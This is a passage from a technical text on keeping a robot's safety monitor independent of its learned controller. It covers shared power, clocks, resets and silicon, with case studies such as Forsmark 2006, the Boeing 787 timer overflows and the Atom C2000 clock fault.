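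A fault on this path affects everything downstream, so a blown main fuse cuts power to both the controller and the monitor. The bus voltage dips when the motors draw a heavy current and rises when they brake, because a motor that slows a moving load acts as a generator. The battery normally absorbs this energy, but some emergency stops disconnect the battery, and the energy then charges the capacitors on the bus unless a braking resistor burns it off. A 10 kg load moving at 2 meters per second has 20 joules of kinetic energy. If half of that flows back into a 48-volt bus with 2 millifarads of capacitance and no braking resistor, the voltage climbs to √(48² + 2 × 10/0.002) ≈ 111 volts. The emergency stop can therefore cause a surge that destroys the monitor's converter.

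A converter that fails with its switching transistor stuck on can put the full bus voltage on a 5-volt rail and destroy every chip connected to it. A processor that suddenly starts heavy work can briefly pull down the output voltage of a regulator it shares with the monitor. Motor drives switch current thousands of times a second, and the resulting electrical noise can corrupt sensor readings. Motor current also shifts the ground voltage. If 100 amperes return through a cable with a resistance of 5 milliohms, one end of the cable is half a volt above the other, so a monitor grounded at one end will misread the voltage of a sensor grounded at the other.

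"Separate power" can mean any of four things:

| The monitor has its own | Faults it is protected from | Faults that still reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | A short circuit on the controller's rail, if a switch or fuse isolates it | Failure of the regulator that feeds both rails |
| Regulator | A failed or overloaded regulator on the controller's side | Dips, surges and loss of the bus |
| Conditioning (filter, surge limiter, small energy store) | Noise, surges and short dips within its ratings | Anything larger or longer, and loss of the battery |
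| Source | Any fault in the main battery or bus | Currents through shared ground and signal wires |

The safety island on NVIDIA's robot computer has its own power rail, but that doesn't show where the rail's power comes from. In *Design of Functionally Safe, AI-Enabled Robotic Systems*, Jones and Narayanan list separate power supply areas among the features a robot's processor should have. These areas are inside one chip, though, and a single converter on the circuit board may feed them all.

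### Two regulators behind one battery

When a wheeled robot drives into an obstacle and its motors stall, they draw far more current than when they are turning. Suppose a 13-volt battery with an internal resistance of 0.02 ohms powers four motors that would each draw 130 amperes when stalled on 12 volts. Together the stalled motors have a resistance of about 0.023 ohms, so the bus voltage falls to 13 × 0.023/(0.023 + 0.02) ≈ 7 volts. With an older battery, whose internal resistance has risen to 0.03 ohms, it falls below 6 volts.

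The controller and the monitor each have a regulator that needs at least 6.5 volts to supply 5 volts. Both keep working with the new battery, but with the old one both regulators drop out and both computers reset, although neither regulator is faulty. The motors still have almost 6 volts and can keep pushing. The obstacle may be a person pinned against a shelf, so the dip tends to come when the monitor is needed. In the notation used earlier, P(M | C) is much larger than P(M).

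WPILib's *roboRIO Brownout and Understanding Current Draw* describes how a controller for student competition robots handles such dips. Below 6.3 volts, it disables the motor outputs to reduce the load on the battery, and keeps them off until the voltage rises above 7.5. The computer may keep running down to about 4.5 volts, so the motors sensibly stop first. But at 6.3 volts the controller also switches off the 5-volt and 3.3-volt pins that power attached devices. A monitor or safety sensor powered from those pins would shut down well before the controller did. Once the battery recovered, the controller could drive the motors again while the monitor was still starting up.

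Separate conditioning can carry the monitor through a short dip. A diode lets current flow from the bus into a capacitor but not back to the motors, and the monitor runs on the stored charge. Leaving losses aside, a capacitor C that discharges from V₁ to V₂ supplies a power P for a time

t = C(V₁² − V₂²)/(2P).

A capacitance of 10 millifarads, discharging from 12 to 6.5 volts, can power a 2-watt monitor for about a quarter of a second. WPILib warns that even a fresh battery is likely to have trouble if the robot draws 240 amperes for more than a second or two, and a stalled robot may push for longer. Powering the monitor for five seconds would take about 200 millifarads. A regulator that can also step voltage up would help, as would a small separate battery, since the monitor needs only 10 joules in that time. The extra battery can go flat unnoticed, though, so it would need testing too.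 A supply-interruption test can show which voltage dips a particular robot survives.

### Current through the signal wires

Two chips with separate batteries can still share power if a signal wire connects them. Most chips have a diode between each signal pin and the supply rail to divert static electricity. If one chip loses power while the other keeps sending it a high signal, current flows through this diode into the unpowered rail. A 3.3-volt signal can raise the rail to around 2.7 volts, enough to run many microcontrollers. Microchip's *Power through I/O* describes a microcontroller that keeps running with its supply off, and warns of permanent damage. Rao describes the same effect in servers and network switches, and puts the current at tens of milliamperes unless a resistor limits it.

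On a robot, unwanted current can flow either way between the monitor and the controller. If the monitor cuts the controller's power, the controller's chip may keep running on current from the monitor's signal line. If the monitor's supply fails, current from the controller may keep the monitor partly powered, at a voltage where its behavior is unspecified, with its "safe to move" output still on. Microchip recommends a buffer or level shifter that disconnects the signal. Texas Instruments' *FAQ* on logic chips describes parts with "back-drive protection", whose pins let through almost no current when their supply is at zero. An *opto-isolator*, which sends the signal across a gap as light, removes the electrical connection.

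### The Forsmark event of 2006

At the Forsmark 1 nuclear reactor in Sweden, a single disturbance reached four supplies that were meant to back each other up. Each of the plant's four safety divisions, A to D, had its own diesel generator and its own *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS). In a UPS, a rectifier charges a battery from the plant's network, and an inverter turns the battery's direct current back into alternating current. Any two divisions were enough to keep the reactor safe. The fullest account is the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009), and KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training center, published a shorter one. On July 25, events ran as follows:

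1. During maintenance in the switchyard outside the plant, an incorrect switching operation caused an arc and a short circuit. Because of another mistake in the same work, the protection that should have isolated the short circuit within 0.1 seconds did not act in time.
2. The voltage dropped, and the generators' control systems tried to raise it again. When circuit breakers then disconnected the plant from the grid, the voltage overshot to about 120% of normal.
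3. The surge passed through the plant's transformers to all four divisions.
4. Within two seconds, the rectifiers and inverters in divisions A and B had shut down. The UPS units in C and D kept working.
5. All four diesel generators started. Those in A and B failed to connect, because the instruments that confirmed their speed took their power from the failed UPS units.
6. Divisions C and D kept the reactor cooled, while the operators lost many of their displays. After 22 minutes they reconnected A and B by hand. The water had fallen to 1.9 meters above the core.

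The loss of the two UPS units was a common-cause failure. The loss of the two diesels was a cascading failure that resulted from a worse design mistake, since the backup could not start without the equipment it was meant to back up. A robot has the same weakness if its reserve battery connects through a switch that needs power from the main bus.

The batteries in A and B were intact when their units shut down. According to the European Nuclear Society, the inverter's protection had acted before the rectifier's. If the rectifier's protection had acted first, it would have cut off the surge, and the inverter could have kept running on the battery. The Nuclear Energy Agency agrees that the event would then have been less severe. In the 1990s the plant had installed these solid-state units in place of motor-generator sets, which have a heavy rotating mass that smooths out surges. KSU reports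 that the new units' protection worked as expected between 85% and 110% of normal voltage, but the surge exceeded that range.

It is less clear why C and D survived. The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes it to "pure chance", meaning small random differences in protective settings, while KSU suggests slight differences between the circuits. On either account, nobody had designed the difference that saved the two divisions. KTH had objected in its *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006) that the UPS supplier's report did not fully explain the failures. According to KSU, the plant's operator and the Swedish nuclear regulator jointly concluded that staff would still have had time to restore power by hand if all four divisions had been lost, but that a core meltdown would have been very probable if staff had been unable to start correcting the situation within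 eight hours.

Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues (2013) conclude in *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* that neither redundancy nor diversity can make up for equipment that is not qualified for the conditions it will meet. The Forsmark incident supports this for redundancy but is weaker evidence about diversity, because all four divisions had the same kind of solid-state supply. If two had kept their motor-generators, those two might well have kept working through the surge.

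The Nuclear Energy Agency found that American, international and German standards commonly assumed safety equipment would be exposed to at most 120% of its nominal voltage, and it recommended that each plant work out its own worst case. For a robot, that means calculating the voltage surge from braking motors as well as checking the battery's rated voltage.

A partial loss of power can also go undetected. Laka Foundation's *EDG failed to start after unintentional loss of two phases* describes how two of the three phases of the grid connection opened at Forsmark 3 in 2013, while the reactor was open for refueling. The voltage inside the plant stayed above 65% of normal, so none of the four diesel generators received a start signal. Similarly, a robot's reserve supply that switches on only when the bus has no voltage would stay off at 6 volts, even though the monitor would already have reset.

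### Stopping by removing power

At Forsmark 1, the protection system acted when instruments in two of its four divisions lost power. It correctly shut down the reactor, but it also opened some relief valves, which released more steam than necessary and lowered the water level. Whether loss of power should trigger an action therefore depends on what the action does.

Many machines are safe once their motors stop. A relay in the motor supply stays closed only while current flows through its coil, and a spring opens it when the current stops. On a robot arm, springs also apply the brakes so the arm does not drop. Many motor drives have a stop input that works the same way. With this design, the monitor and the motors can share a power source, because a dead battery stops them both.

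The monitor's own power rail should supply the relay's coil, so that the relay opens whenever that rail fails. If the motors' supply powers the coil instead, the monitor can lose power while the motors keep running.

A relay that opens when its coil loses power protects against loss of power better than against other faults. A surge can destroy the transistor that controls the coil, leaving the coil permanently on. A dip can reset the monitor without opening the relay, because a relay typically needs much less voltage to stay closed than to close. The monitor's circuit should therefore switch the coil off whenever the monitor's supply leaves the permitted range, and keep it off until the monitor has restarted and checked itself.

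### A shared source in a published safety case

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) discusses a "strawman", a trial safety case meant to start a discussion, for a hypothetical robot that floats on a spent nuclear fuel pond and must not hit the pond's walls or contents. In Method 1, the first of two, whiskers around the robot press small switches when they touch something. The switches open safety relays, which cut the power to the propellers. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that this method could be used now.

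Method 2 lets the robot steer away instead. A learned image classifier looks for obstacles, and a conventional ultrasonic or lidar sensor does the same job because nobody can yet make a safety claim for the classifier. If either raises an alarm, a rule-based program chooses a response and a conventional controller drives the propellers. The tools for verifying such a program to the required standard do not exist yet.

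Autonomy and Verification's *Argument A1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.1.1.4.1*, one of the web pages that make up the safety case, describes the power arrangement. The collision sensor, decision program and conventional controller share a power source and its conditioning. The propeller motors use the same source but have their own conditioning, which makes the electronics less vulnerable to fluctuations from the motors. An opto-isolator separates the classifier's output from the decision program. According to the page, the motors need no independent backup because their ultimate safe state is to have no power.

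The argument holds for a complete loss of the power source, because the propellers stop and a slow floating robot drifts. The page's inference that the decision program is suitably segregated from the classifier is weaker. It rests on the program sharing its power source and conditioning with the collision sensor. That shows segregation only if the classifier's own supply is separate, or at least cannot disturb the one they share.

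The separate conditioning causes a larger problem. It keeps motor noise away from the electronics, but it also lets the propellers keep running when the electronics' converter fails. The collision sensor, the decision program and the controller then stop together, and in a walled pond the robot will soon hit something unless the propellers stop first. Whether they do depends on how the motors behave when they no longer receive commands, and on whether the watchdog, a timer that forces a safe state when the software freezes, still has power.

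Autonomy and Verification's *Argument A1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.1.1.3.1* assumes up to four dangerous failures a year without the safety function, two for each of two hazards, and multiplies them by a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴ to get 1.2 × 10⁻³ accidents a year. One converter failure of the kind just described every 830 years would double that figure. A converter that fails once in a million hours would reach that rate if one in seven of its failures left the propellers running.

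The page states that the safety function is not entirely independent. The stakes are low, since a worker would receive less than 2 millisieverts of radiation in an accident. For worse consequences, it suggests either a timer that cuts propeller power if the robot has not avoided the obstacle in time, or using Method 1 alongside Method 2. The power arrangement is a reason to include one of these from the start. A cheap relay that opens when the electronics' rail fails would make the shared source acceptable for this robot.

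### Robots that fall without power

The same relay would be dangerous on a legged robot. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, part of the software documentation for its four-legged Spot, warns that abruptly turning off motor power makes the robot drop. Spot therefore has two ways to stop, described in the company's *E-Stop Service*. "CUT" removes motor power at once, while "SETTLE_THEN_CUT" has the robot try to halt and sit down first. The gentler stop works only while the battery, the leg-control computer and the motors are all working.

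Low charge is the easier case, because the robot can sit down while it still has enough energy. The stop threshold has to leave enough charge for the whole maneuver. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* says that the company's four-legged robot may stop or cut motor power when the battery is low, and tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 meter on flat ground. A blown fuse or loose battery connector gives no warning, so the robot needs stored energy on the motors' side of the break.

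Lowering a humanoid safely after a power failure takes much more energy than running its monitor. If the robot takes two seconds to crouch and uses 500 watts, it needs 1,000 joules, while a 2-watt monitor uses 4 joules in the same time. A capacitor bank that discharges from 48 to 36 volts would need a capacitance of about 2 farads to supply the 1,000 joules. A backup battery for the monitor alone would not keep the robot from falling, because the joint sensors, the motor drives and the computer that keeps the robot balanced also need backup power.

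Some motor drives can instead connect a motor's windings together so that the motor resists being turned, which needs little or no outside power. A four-legged robot in a stable stance might then sink slowly to the ground, but a two-legged robot in mid-step would still topple.

Stored energy also removes the advantage of the simple relay, because disconnecting the battery no longer stops the motors. If the controller caused the problem, it could use the reserve to keep the robot walking. The monitor therefore has to allow enough time for a controlled stop and then cut power to the motors, even if the controller has not finished.

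## Separate clocks, resets and timers

A monitor that gives a robot two seconds to crouch before cutting motor power measures that time by counting clock ticks. In a processor, a *clock* is an electrical signal that switches between high and low at a steady rate. Each tick advances the circuits one step, so the clock sets the pace of the calculations as well as the timers. The ticks come from an *oscillator*, usually a quartz crystal that vibrates at a fixed frequency.

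One oscillator usually feeds many parts. On a development board that Texas Instruments (2018) describes, a crystal vibrates 25 million times a second (25 MHz) and feeds a *phase-locked loop* (PLL), a circuit that generates a new frequency from the one it receives. If the PLL multiplied the crystal's frequency by 80, for example, it would give the processors a 2,000 MHz clock. Branches then carry the signal, often at lower frequencies, to memory, network ports and timers.

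A monitor with "its own clock" may have a separate clock output, frequency generator or oscillator. With a separate output, a short circuit on the controller's branch of the clock won't necessarily stop the monitor. A separate frequency generator, or phase-locked loop (PLL), also protects the monitor if software sets the controller's PLL to the wrong frequency. Only a separate oscillator protects the monitor if the controller's crystal stops or changes speed.

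With some chips, the robot maker can choose whether to give the safety monitor its own clock crystal. On the TDA4VM, a processor with a safety island, the island and the main processors can share a crystal or have one each, according to Texas Instruments' FAQ. Two crystals avoid a common-cause failure, but the company does not consider them a "hard requirement", because the island keeps working on the shared crystal if the main processors fail. This reasoning does not address a fault in the crystal itself. On the related AM69, the second oscillator is off by default after power-up, according to Texas Instruments (2022), so a second crystal on the circuit board does not prove that the chip uses it.

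### A shared oscillator at half speed

Suppose a warehouse robot's controller and monitor share an oscillator. The controller sends the monitor a message every 50 milliseconds, and the monitor stops the robot if no message arrives for 100 milliseconds. The motor drives have their own clocks and hold the last speed they received, 1.5 meters per second. If the controller freezes just after sending a message, the robot travels 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 meters before the monitor reacts.

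If the oscillator slows to half speed, each tick takes twice as long, so the monitor's 100 ms timeout lasts 200 ms. If the controller then freezes, the robot travels 30 cm before the monitor reacts. The controller's messages are actually 100 ms apart, but the monitor counts 50 ms between them, so until the controller freezes, both systems report that everything is on time.

If the monitor's clock runs at half speed, its timeouts take longer, but some other checks become stricter. For example, if the monitor calculates speed by counting wheel pulses in a fixed interval, that interval lasts twice as long and contains twice as many pulses. A robot moving at 1.5 meters per second appears to move at 3 meters per second, and a speed limit would stop it. A clock running at double speed has the opposite effects. It shortens a 100 ms timeout to a harmless 50 ms, but the same robot appears to move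 at 0.75 meters per second and could exceed its speed limit undetected. The monitor therefore needs protection against both slow and fast clocks.

Some chips can switch to exactly half speed by design. In the AM69's manual, Texas Instruments (2022) describes a setting that switches the chip to a built-in 12.5 MHz oscillator if the main one stops. The main crystal can have one of several frequencies between 19.2 and 27 MHz, according to the data sheet (Texas Instruments, 2023). With a 25 MHz crystal, the switch halves the speed.

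The backup clock exists so that the safety island can still bring the machine to a safe state. But timers that depend on the main clock slow down with it, so a monitor that allows two seconds for a crouch would cut the power after four seconds unless its software corrects for this. The chip registers the stopped oscillator as an internal error, but developers still have to configure the chip to signal that error on an external pin and connect a circuit that responds. If they do neither and set up no internal alarm, the robot could keep driving as in the example.

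### Comparing two clocks

The most direct remedy is to check one clock against another. The TDA4VM has comparators for this, each with one counter for ticks of a reference clock and another for ticks of the clock under test. In one millisecond, a 12.5 MHz reference produces 12,500 ticks and a healthy 25 MHz clock produces 25,000. If the clock under test slows to half speed, its count reaches only 12,500, and the comparator raises an error. A mismatch does not show which clock is wrong, but the monitor can stop the robot either way.

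Developers choose the reference in software, and it must come from a different oscillator than the clock being tested. If two PLLs share a crystal that slows down, they slow down together, so their ratio stays correct and the test misses the fault. A cheap oscillator is good enough for the reference. Many chips contain an *RC oscillator*, which is timed by a resistor and a capacitor instead of a crystal. It may be wrong by a few percent, but that is accurate enough to detect a clock running at half speed.

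The comparison also has to trigger a response, and software can't respond if the clock it runs on has stopped.

### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a timer that resets the processor or stops the motors if it runs out, which healthy software prevents by restarting it regularly. Many watchdogs run on the processor's own clock. DigiKey's *The Growing Importance of Watchdog Functionality in MCU Applications* warns that these don't help if that clock stops, and notes that static electricity can easily disturb an oscillator. In the half-speed example, such a watchdog would wait twice as long before acting.

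A watchdog with its own oscillator can detect that the monitor's clock has slowed, if the watchdog's time limit is short enough. To detect a clock running at half speed, the limit must be less than twice the normal interval between signals from the monitor's software. With a 100 ms limit, software that normally signals every 60 ms would trigger the watchdog at half speed, because the signals would come every 120 ms. Software that normally signals every 40 ms would not, because its signals would still come every 80 ms.

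Smaller errors still go undetected: with signals every 60 ms and a limit of 100 ms, the clock can slow to 60% of its normal speed. The monitor's own 100 ms timeout then lasts 167 ms, and the robot travels 25 cm in that time. A limit of 70 ms would reduce the worst-case distance to about 17.5 cm. Designers should use the worst-case timeout, not the nominal one, when they calculate how far the robot must stay from people.

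A *windowed watchdog* also rejects signals that come too early. If it accepts signals only between 50 and 70 ms after the last one, it detects a clock that runs more than 20% fast, as well as software stuck in a loop that keeps restarting the watchdog. A plain watchdog would accept the early signals in both cases.

A narrow window can cause false alarms, because even healthy software varies in its timing, for instance when it waits for memory that the controller is using. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, describes watchdogs that count errors and reset the processor only after several. This lets the system recover from a brief delay, but at half speed, each late signal the watchdog tolerates gives the robot another 120 ms, or 18 cm of travel.

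Watchdogs can also fail without anyone noticing. As long as a processor signals in time, there is no way to tell whether its watchdog would act if it didn't, according to a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices. Microchip's *WDT Windowed Test* sends the watchdog a badly timed signal in one case and no signal in another, and checks for a reset each time. A robot can run this test at start-up, while its motors are off.

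Even a perfect watchdog checks only timing, so a learned controller can mistake a kneeling worker for a box and still pass by sending every signal on time. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* explains that IEC 61508 recommends giving watchdogs a separate time base and combining timing checks with logical checks, which confirm that a program runs its steps in the right order. Logical checks would reveal that the program had skipped the person detector, but not that the detector had given the wrong answer.

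### On the chip or off it

Engineers disagree about whether a watchdog can be on the same chip as the processor it monitors. Tom Meany of Analog Devices writes in *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* that some outside assessors insist on separate chips for watchdogs and supply-voltage monitors, because these are the diagnostics of last resort, although IEC 61508 does not require this.

He argues against it, saying that an on-chip diagnostic usually has a different design from the circuit it checks, so the two are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. When they do fail together, the cause is often electrical interference, a power supply problem or overheating, which would probably affect a separate chip too. On-chip diagnostics also cost less, take up no extra space on the circuit board and can run more often.

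In a safety manual for a family of microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2024) "highly recommends" an external watchdog in addition to the ones on the chip, because an external one has its own clock, reset and power. This partly answers Meany's argument, because although two chips a few centimeters apart may well overheat together, a stopped crystal or a stuck reset line on one need not affect the other. An external watchdog loses this benefit if the board designer powers both chips from one regulator or feeds both from one oscillator.

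A watchdog that can only reset a robot's processor depends on that processor to restart and then stop the motors. An external watchdog wired to the motor relay can stop them even if the processor never restarts.

### When separate clocks drift apart

Separate clocks drift apart because no two oscillators run at exactly the same speed. The AM69 data sheet allows a crystal error of up to 100 parts per million, which changes a 100 ms timeout by only 0.01 ms. But if one clock runs 100 parts per million fast and the other 100 parts per million slow, they drift 100 ms apart in a little over eight minutes. If the controller timestamps each camera image from its own clock and the monitor checks the timestamp against the monitor's clock, the monitor will soon reject fresh images or accept old ones.

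Systems with separate clocks usually keep common time by having one system send time signals that the others follow. This couples them again, since a faulty sender can give every receiver the wrong time. Electronic Products & Technology (2005) recommends windowed watchdogs for this arrangement. A plain watchdog in the receiver detects a silent or slow sender, and a windowed one also detects a fast sender or several conflicting senders. The monitor can limit the damage further by using the shared time only to check how old data is and timing everything else with its own oscillator.

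### Who can restart whom

A *reset* returns a processor to its starting state and runs its program from the beginning. If both systems share one reset line, restarting the controller also restarts the monitor, which leaves the robot unmonitored until the monitor is running again. The monitor should be able to reset the controller, but not the other way round. A design that let the controller reset the monitor would fail the test of a doer that tries to cause an accident, because the controller could keep the monitor restarting forever.

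The TDA4VM follows this rule. According to its data sheet (Texas Instruments, 2021), a reset on the main side restarts only that side, while a reset on the safety side restarts the whole chip. On the company's AM64x chips, either of the two warm-reset pins restarts both sides by default, and the safety side keeps running during a main-side reset only if software has configured "reset isolation" (Texas Instruments, 2020). Two robots with the same AM64x chip can therefore differ in whether a controller crash also restarts the monitor.

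Systems that run separately can still depend on each other to start. The safety island on NVIDIA's Orin, an earlier chip than the Thor, has its own crystal and voltage rail. But NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)*, written for cars, states that the island has no permanent memory, so the main chip's *bootloader* (the program that starts the others) has to load its software. The island therefore cannot start unless the main chip does. Texas Instruments' *MCU RESET ISOLATION* describes a similar arrangement on the AM62x, where the bootloader first checks a marker in memory that shows whether the safety core is already isolated. Without such a check, a restarting controller might load a new copy of the monitor's program over the running one.

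What the motors do during a restart depends on the drives. If they hold the last speed they received and the controller takes two seconds to restart, a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second travels 3 meters with nothing steering it. A drive that stops by itself after 50 ms without a command would begin braking within 7.5 cm. For a robot that is safe with its motors off, a sound start-up runs as follows:

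1. The motors stay off while either processor is in reset. A resistor or spring holds the stop path in its "stop" position, because a processor in reset does not control its output pins.
2. The monitor starts, compares its clocks and tests its watchdog.
3. The controller starts, and the monitor checks that its signals arrive on time.
4. The monitor enables the motors, and the robot waits for a deliberate command before it moves.

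After any restart, the sequence begins again at step 1. A walking robot cannot go through it in mid-step, so its drives or a backup controller have to keep it standing, or lower it, while the failed processor restarts. That backup needs a clock and a reset line that the failure does not affect.

### The Boeing 787's 248-day limit

Separate clocks and resets do not help if every unit has the same timer fault. The Boeing 787 airliner has four main generator control units, which manage the generators on its engines. In a directive in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a software counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four units had been switched on at the same time, they would shut down together and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, whatever the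 phase of flight. The FAA believed this could lead to loss of control. Boeing had found the fault in laboratory tests.

The directive does not give the size of the counter, but the 248-day figure makes it very likely that the counter is a signed 32-bit number that advances every hundredth of a second. Such a counter reaches its limit of 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647 after about 21,474,836 seconds, or 248.55 days.

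Four separate oscillators would hardly have helped, because an oscillator accurate to 100 parts per million would shift the moment of failure by at most 36 minutes in 248 days. Switching the units on a few days apart would have spread out the failures much more. The FAA instead ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later replaced this order with a requirement to install new software.

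The 787 had other time limits of this kind. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) cites a report that all three of the aircraft's flight control modules might reset at the same time after 22 days of continuous power. In another directive, from March 2020, the FAA warned that after 51 days the aircraft could lose the function that checks whether data on its internal network are out of date. This function is itself a monitor, and it could fail without warning. If a network switch then failed as well, both pilots' displays might show old airspeed or altitude readings as valid.

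If one power switch starts both the controller and the monitor, and both use the same operating system or timer code, a counter overflow could disable them at the same time. Warehouse robots that swap batteries without shutting down could run for months, long enough for some counters to overflow. Developers can look for such faults by starting every counter just below its limit and watching what happens when it overflows. Until they have done this, operators can restart the two systems on different days, with the robot parked.

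### The Atom C2000's failing clock outputs

Clock circuits also wear out. In early 2017, Intel published an erratum, AVR54, for the Atom C2000, a processor it had sold since 2013 for small servers, routers and storage devices. According to the erratum, reproduced in *Semi-Critical Intel Atom C2000 SoC Flaw Discovered, Hardware Fix Required* (Smith, 2017), two of the chip's clock outputs "may stop functioning", and the system can then no longer start. These outputs time the connection that many manufacturers used to read the start-up program from its memory chip. Intel attributed the fault to a circuit element that degraded too quickly under heavy use, after several years of service.

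Cisco's *Clock Signal Component Issue* describes this kind of fault from a customer's view. Cisco does not name its supplier, but Smith lists Cisco routers among the products that the Atom fault affected. Cisco expected the first failures after about 18 months of running time and a noticeable rise from the third year. It knew of no warning signs and no way to test for an approaching failure. An Intel forum moderator told the user QWang2 that Intel had fixed the fault in a later version of the chip. Existing boards needed a hardware change.

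The erratum concerns the clock outputs, not the main oscillator, so a test of the oscillator might pass while an output was dead. A monitor that took its clock from that output would stop, even if the controller on the chip kept running. Giving the monitor its own oscillator would remove this dependence, unless the monitor ran on a second C2000. According to Smith, every C2000 had the flaw, and heat and workload determined how soon it caused a failure. Two in the same robot would run for the same hours in similar heat, so both might fail in the same year, though probably not on the same day.

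The time between the two failures helps only if someone notices the first. A processor that needs the faulty output only at start-up might run normally until its next restart, which a watchdog could trigger at any time. If the monitor's processor then fails to start, the motors have to stay off without relying on it.

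## Separate silicon

A monitor with its own power supply, oscillator and reset line can still be on the same chip as the learned controller. Most large robot processors are *systems on a chip*. One piece of silicon, the *die*, holds general-purpose processor cores (the CPU), a graphics processor (GPU) that runs the neural networks, and the *interconnect*, the wiring that links them to each other and to memory. Putting the monitor on a separate chip does not remove every shared fault, as the flaw in every Atom C2000 shows.

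Designers can choose between four degrees of separation:

- *Software partitions*: the controller and the monitor run on the same processor, and a hypervisor keeps them apart.
- *A safety island*: the monitor has its own small processors on the controller's chip.
- *A second chip of the same type*.
- *A second chip of a different type*.

The table shows which faults can still reach both systems.

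| Fault | Software partitions | Safety island | Second chip, same type | Second chip, different type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | Reaches both | Reaches both | Only through shared cooling or a hot enclosure | Only through shared cooling or a hot enclosure |
| Stress from the chip's package | Reaches both | Reaches both, but unequally | Separate packages, but they wear in the same way | Separate packages that wear differently |
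| Local defect in the silicon | Reaches both if they share the core or cache | Reaches both if it is in shared wiring | Stays in one chip | Stays in one chip |
| Busy or faulty memory and interconnect | Reaches both | Reaches both wherever the island uses them | Stays in one chip | Stays in one chip |
| Design error in the chip | Reaches both | Reaches both if they use the same circuit or copies of it | Reaches both | Only if both makers used the same circuit design |

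Heat travels easily through silicon, so if the GPU's cooling fails, an island on the same die soon gets hot too. Temperature changes also cause package stress, because silicon and the plastic around it expand by different amounts. Hoovinalli explains in *'Mind The Gap' Between Redundant Hardware Elements for Functional Safety* that this stress can crack the chip, deform its metal wiring or shift the values its circuits produce. The stress is greatest at the center of the die. Two voltage references next to each other might drift in the same direction, and a circuit that compares them would not detect the drift.

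Hoovinalli recommends placing duplicate circuits far apart, keeping their wiring from overlapping and putting a protective guard ring around each. Distance also helps against local defects and against *latch-up*, in which a stray current path switches on and keeps conducting until the power goes off. Software partitions don't provide this distance. If a core's multiplier is defective, every program that runs on that core can get wrong results.

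### Competition for memory

On most robot computers, the CPU and the GPU use the same memory chips. The connection to those chips has a limited *bandwidth*, the amount of data it can carry per second, and a large neural network can use most of it. A monitor on the CPU then waits longer for its data. The car standard's definition of interference does not cover this delay, because the controller is working correctly.

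In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) measured the delay on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer whose CPU and GPU share 273 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. They ran four tasks on the CPU while a language model generated text on the GPU. Three resemble the work of a monitor that watches a robot's surroundings: mapping nearby obstacles, finding neighboring points to line up scans, and estimating distances from two camera images. The fourth was looking up stored information. The tasks ran 1.7 to 2.5 times slower than without the language model. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, they did not slow down.

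Suppose a monitor normally takes 30 milliseconds to check a lidar scan and receives a new scan every 50 milliseconds. If it runs 2.5 times slower, each check takes 75 milliseconds, so the monitor has to skip scans. A robot moving at 1.5 meters per second travels almost 7 cm farther during each check.

The CPU gets less access to memory because the GPU has far more requests in progress at any moment. An 8-billion-parameter language model also reads about 15 gigabytes to produce one *token* (a word or part of a word), while Zhang and Ma's most demanding CPU task moves at most 1.6 gigabytes per cycle.

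Simple remedies did not work. Restricting the language model to 8 of the GPU's 48 processing units made little difference. Even with the AI models paused whenever a CPU task was active, one task still missed 84.8% of its deadlines, because a pause took effect only after the current pass through the network finished. A pass took about 70 milliseconds for a token and 285 for an image, while typical deadlines for the CPU tasks were 45 to 70 milliseconds.

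Zhang and Ma's own scheduler divides the neural networks' work into short units and starts a unit only if the CPU tasks can tolerate the delay. It kept missed deadlines below their 2% target for every task. That may be good enough for ordinary perception, but a monitor that runs ten times a second and misses 2% of its deadlines would miss 720 an hour. The scheduler is also implemented by modifying the software that runs the AI models, so a monitor that relied on it for timing would depend on part of the controller.

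NVIDIA's Thor chip has the same memory bandwidth as the DGX Spark and also shares it between CPU and GPU, so contention is likely there too. The slowdown may differ because the chips have different CPU cores. A safety island avoids the problem if its program and data fit in its own memory, and a second chip with separate memory avoids it altogether.

### Paired cores

Many safety processors use *paired cores*, also called lockstep cores. Two identical cores run the same instructions on the same inputs, and a small circuit called a comparator checks that their outputs match. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes this as the dominant safety mechanism for processors that must meet the car industry's strictest requirements.

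If a stray particle flips a bit in one core, the outputs differ and the comparator raises an error. The comparison doesn't show which core is right, so the usual response is to stop the machine or reset both cores.

The comparator cannot detect a mistake in the program, because both cores run the same program and produce the same wrong result. Suppose a programmer forgets to convert units, so the monitor compares a distance in centimeters with a limit in meters. If a person is 80 cm away and the limit is 2 meters, both cores find that 80 is greater than 2 and report that the path is clear. Paired cores would not have caught the Boeing 787's counter overflow either, because both counters would have overflowed on the same tick.

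Some physical faults also affect both cores alike. A short voltage dip can corrupt the same instruction in each, so some designs run one core a few clock cycles behind the other. If both cores read the same corrupted number from memory, both compute the same wrong result. Safety processors therefore often use *error-correcting memory*, which stores extra check bits with each piece of data so that it can correct one flipped bit and detect two.

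Pairing works well for a few small cores, but duplicating a large GPU would be expensive. In practice, a robot may have paired cores for its monitor and none for its neural network. Running the network twice would reveal some hardware faults, but not mistakes that the network has learned.

### Silent computing errors

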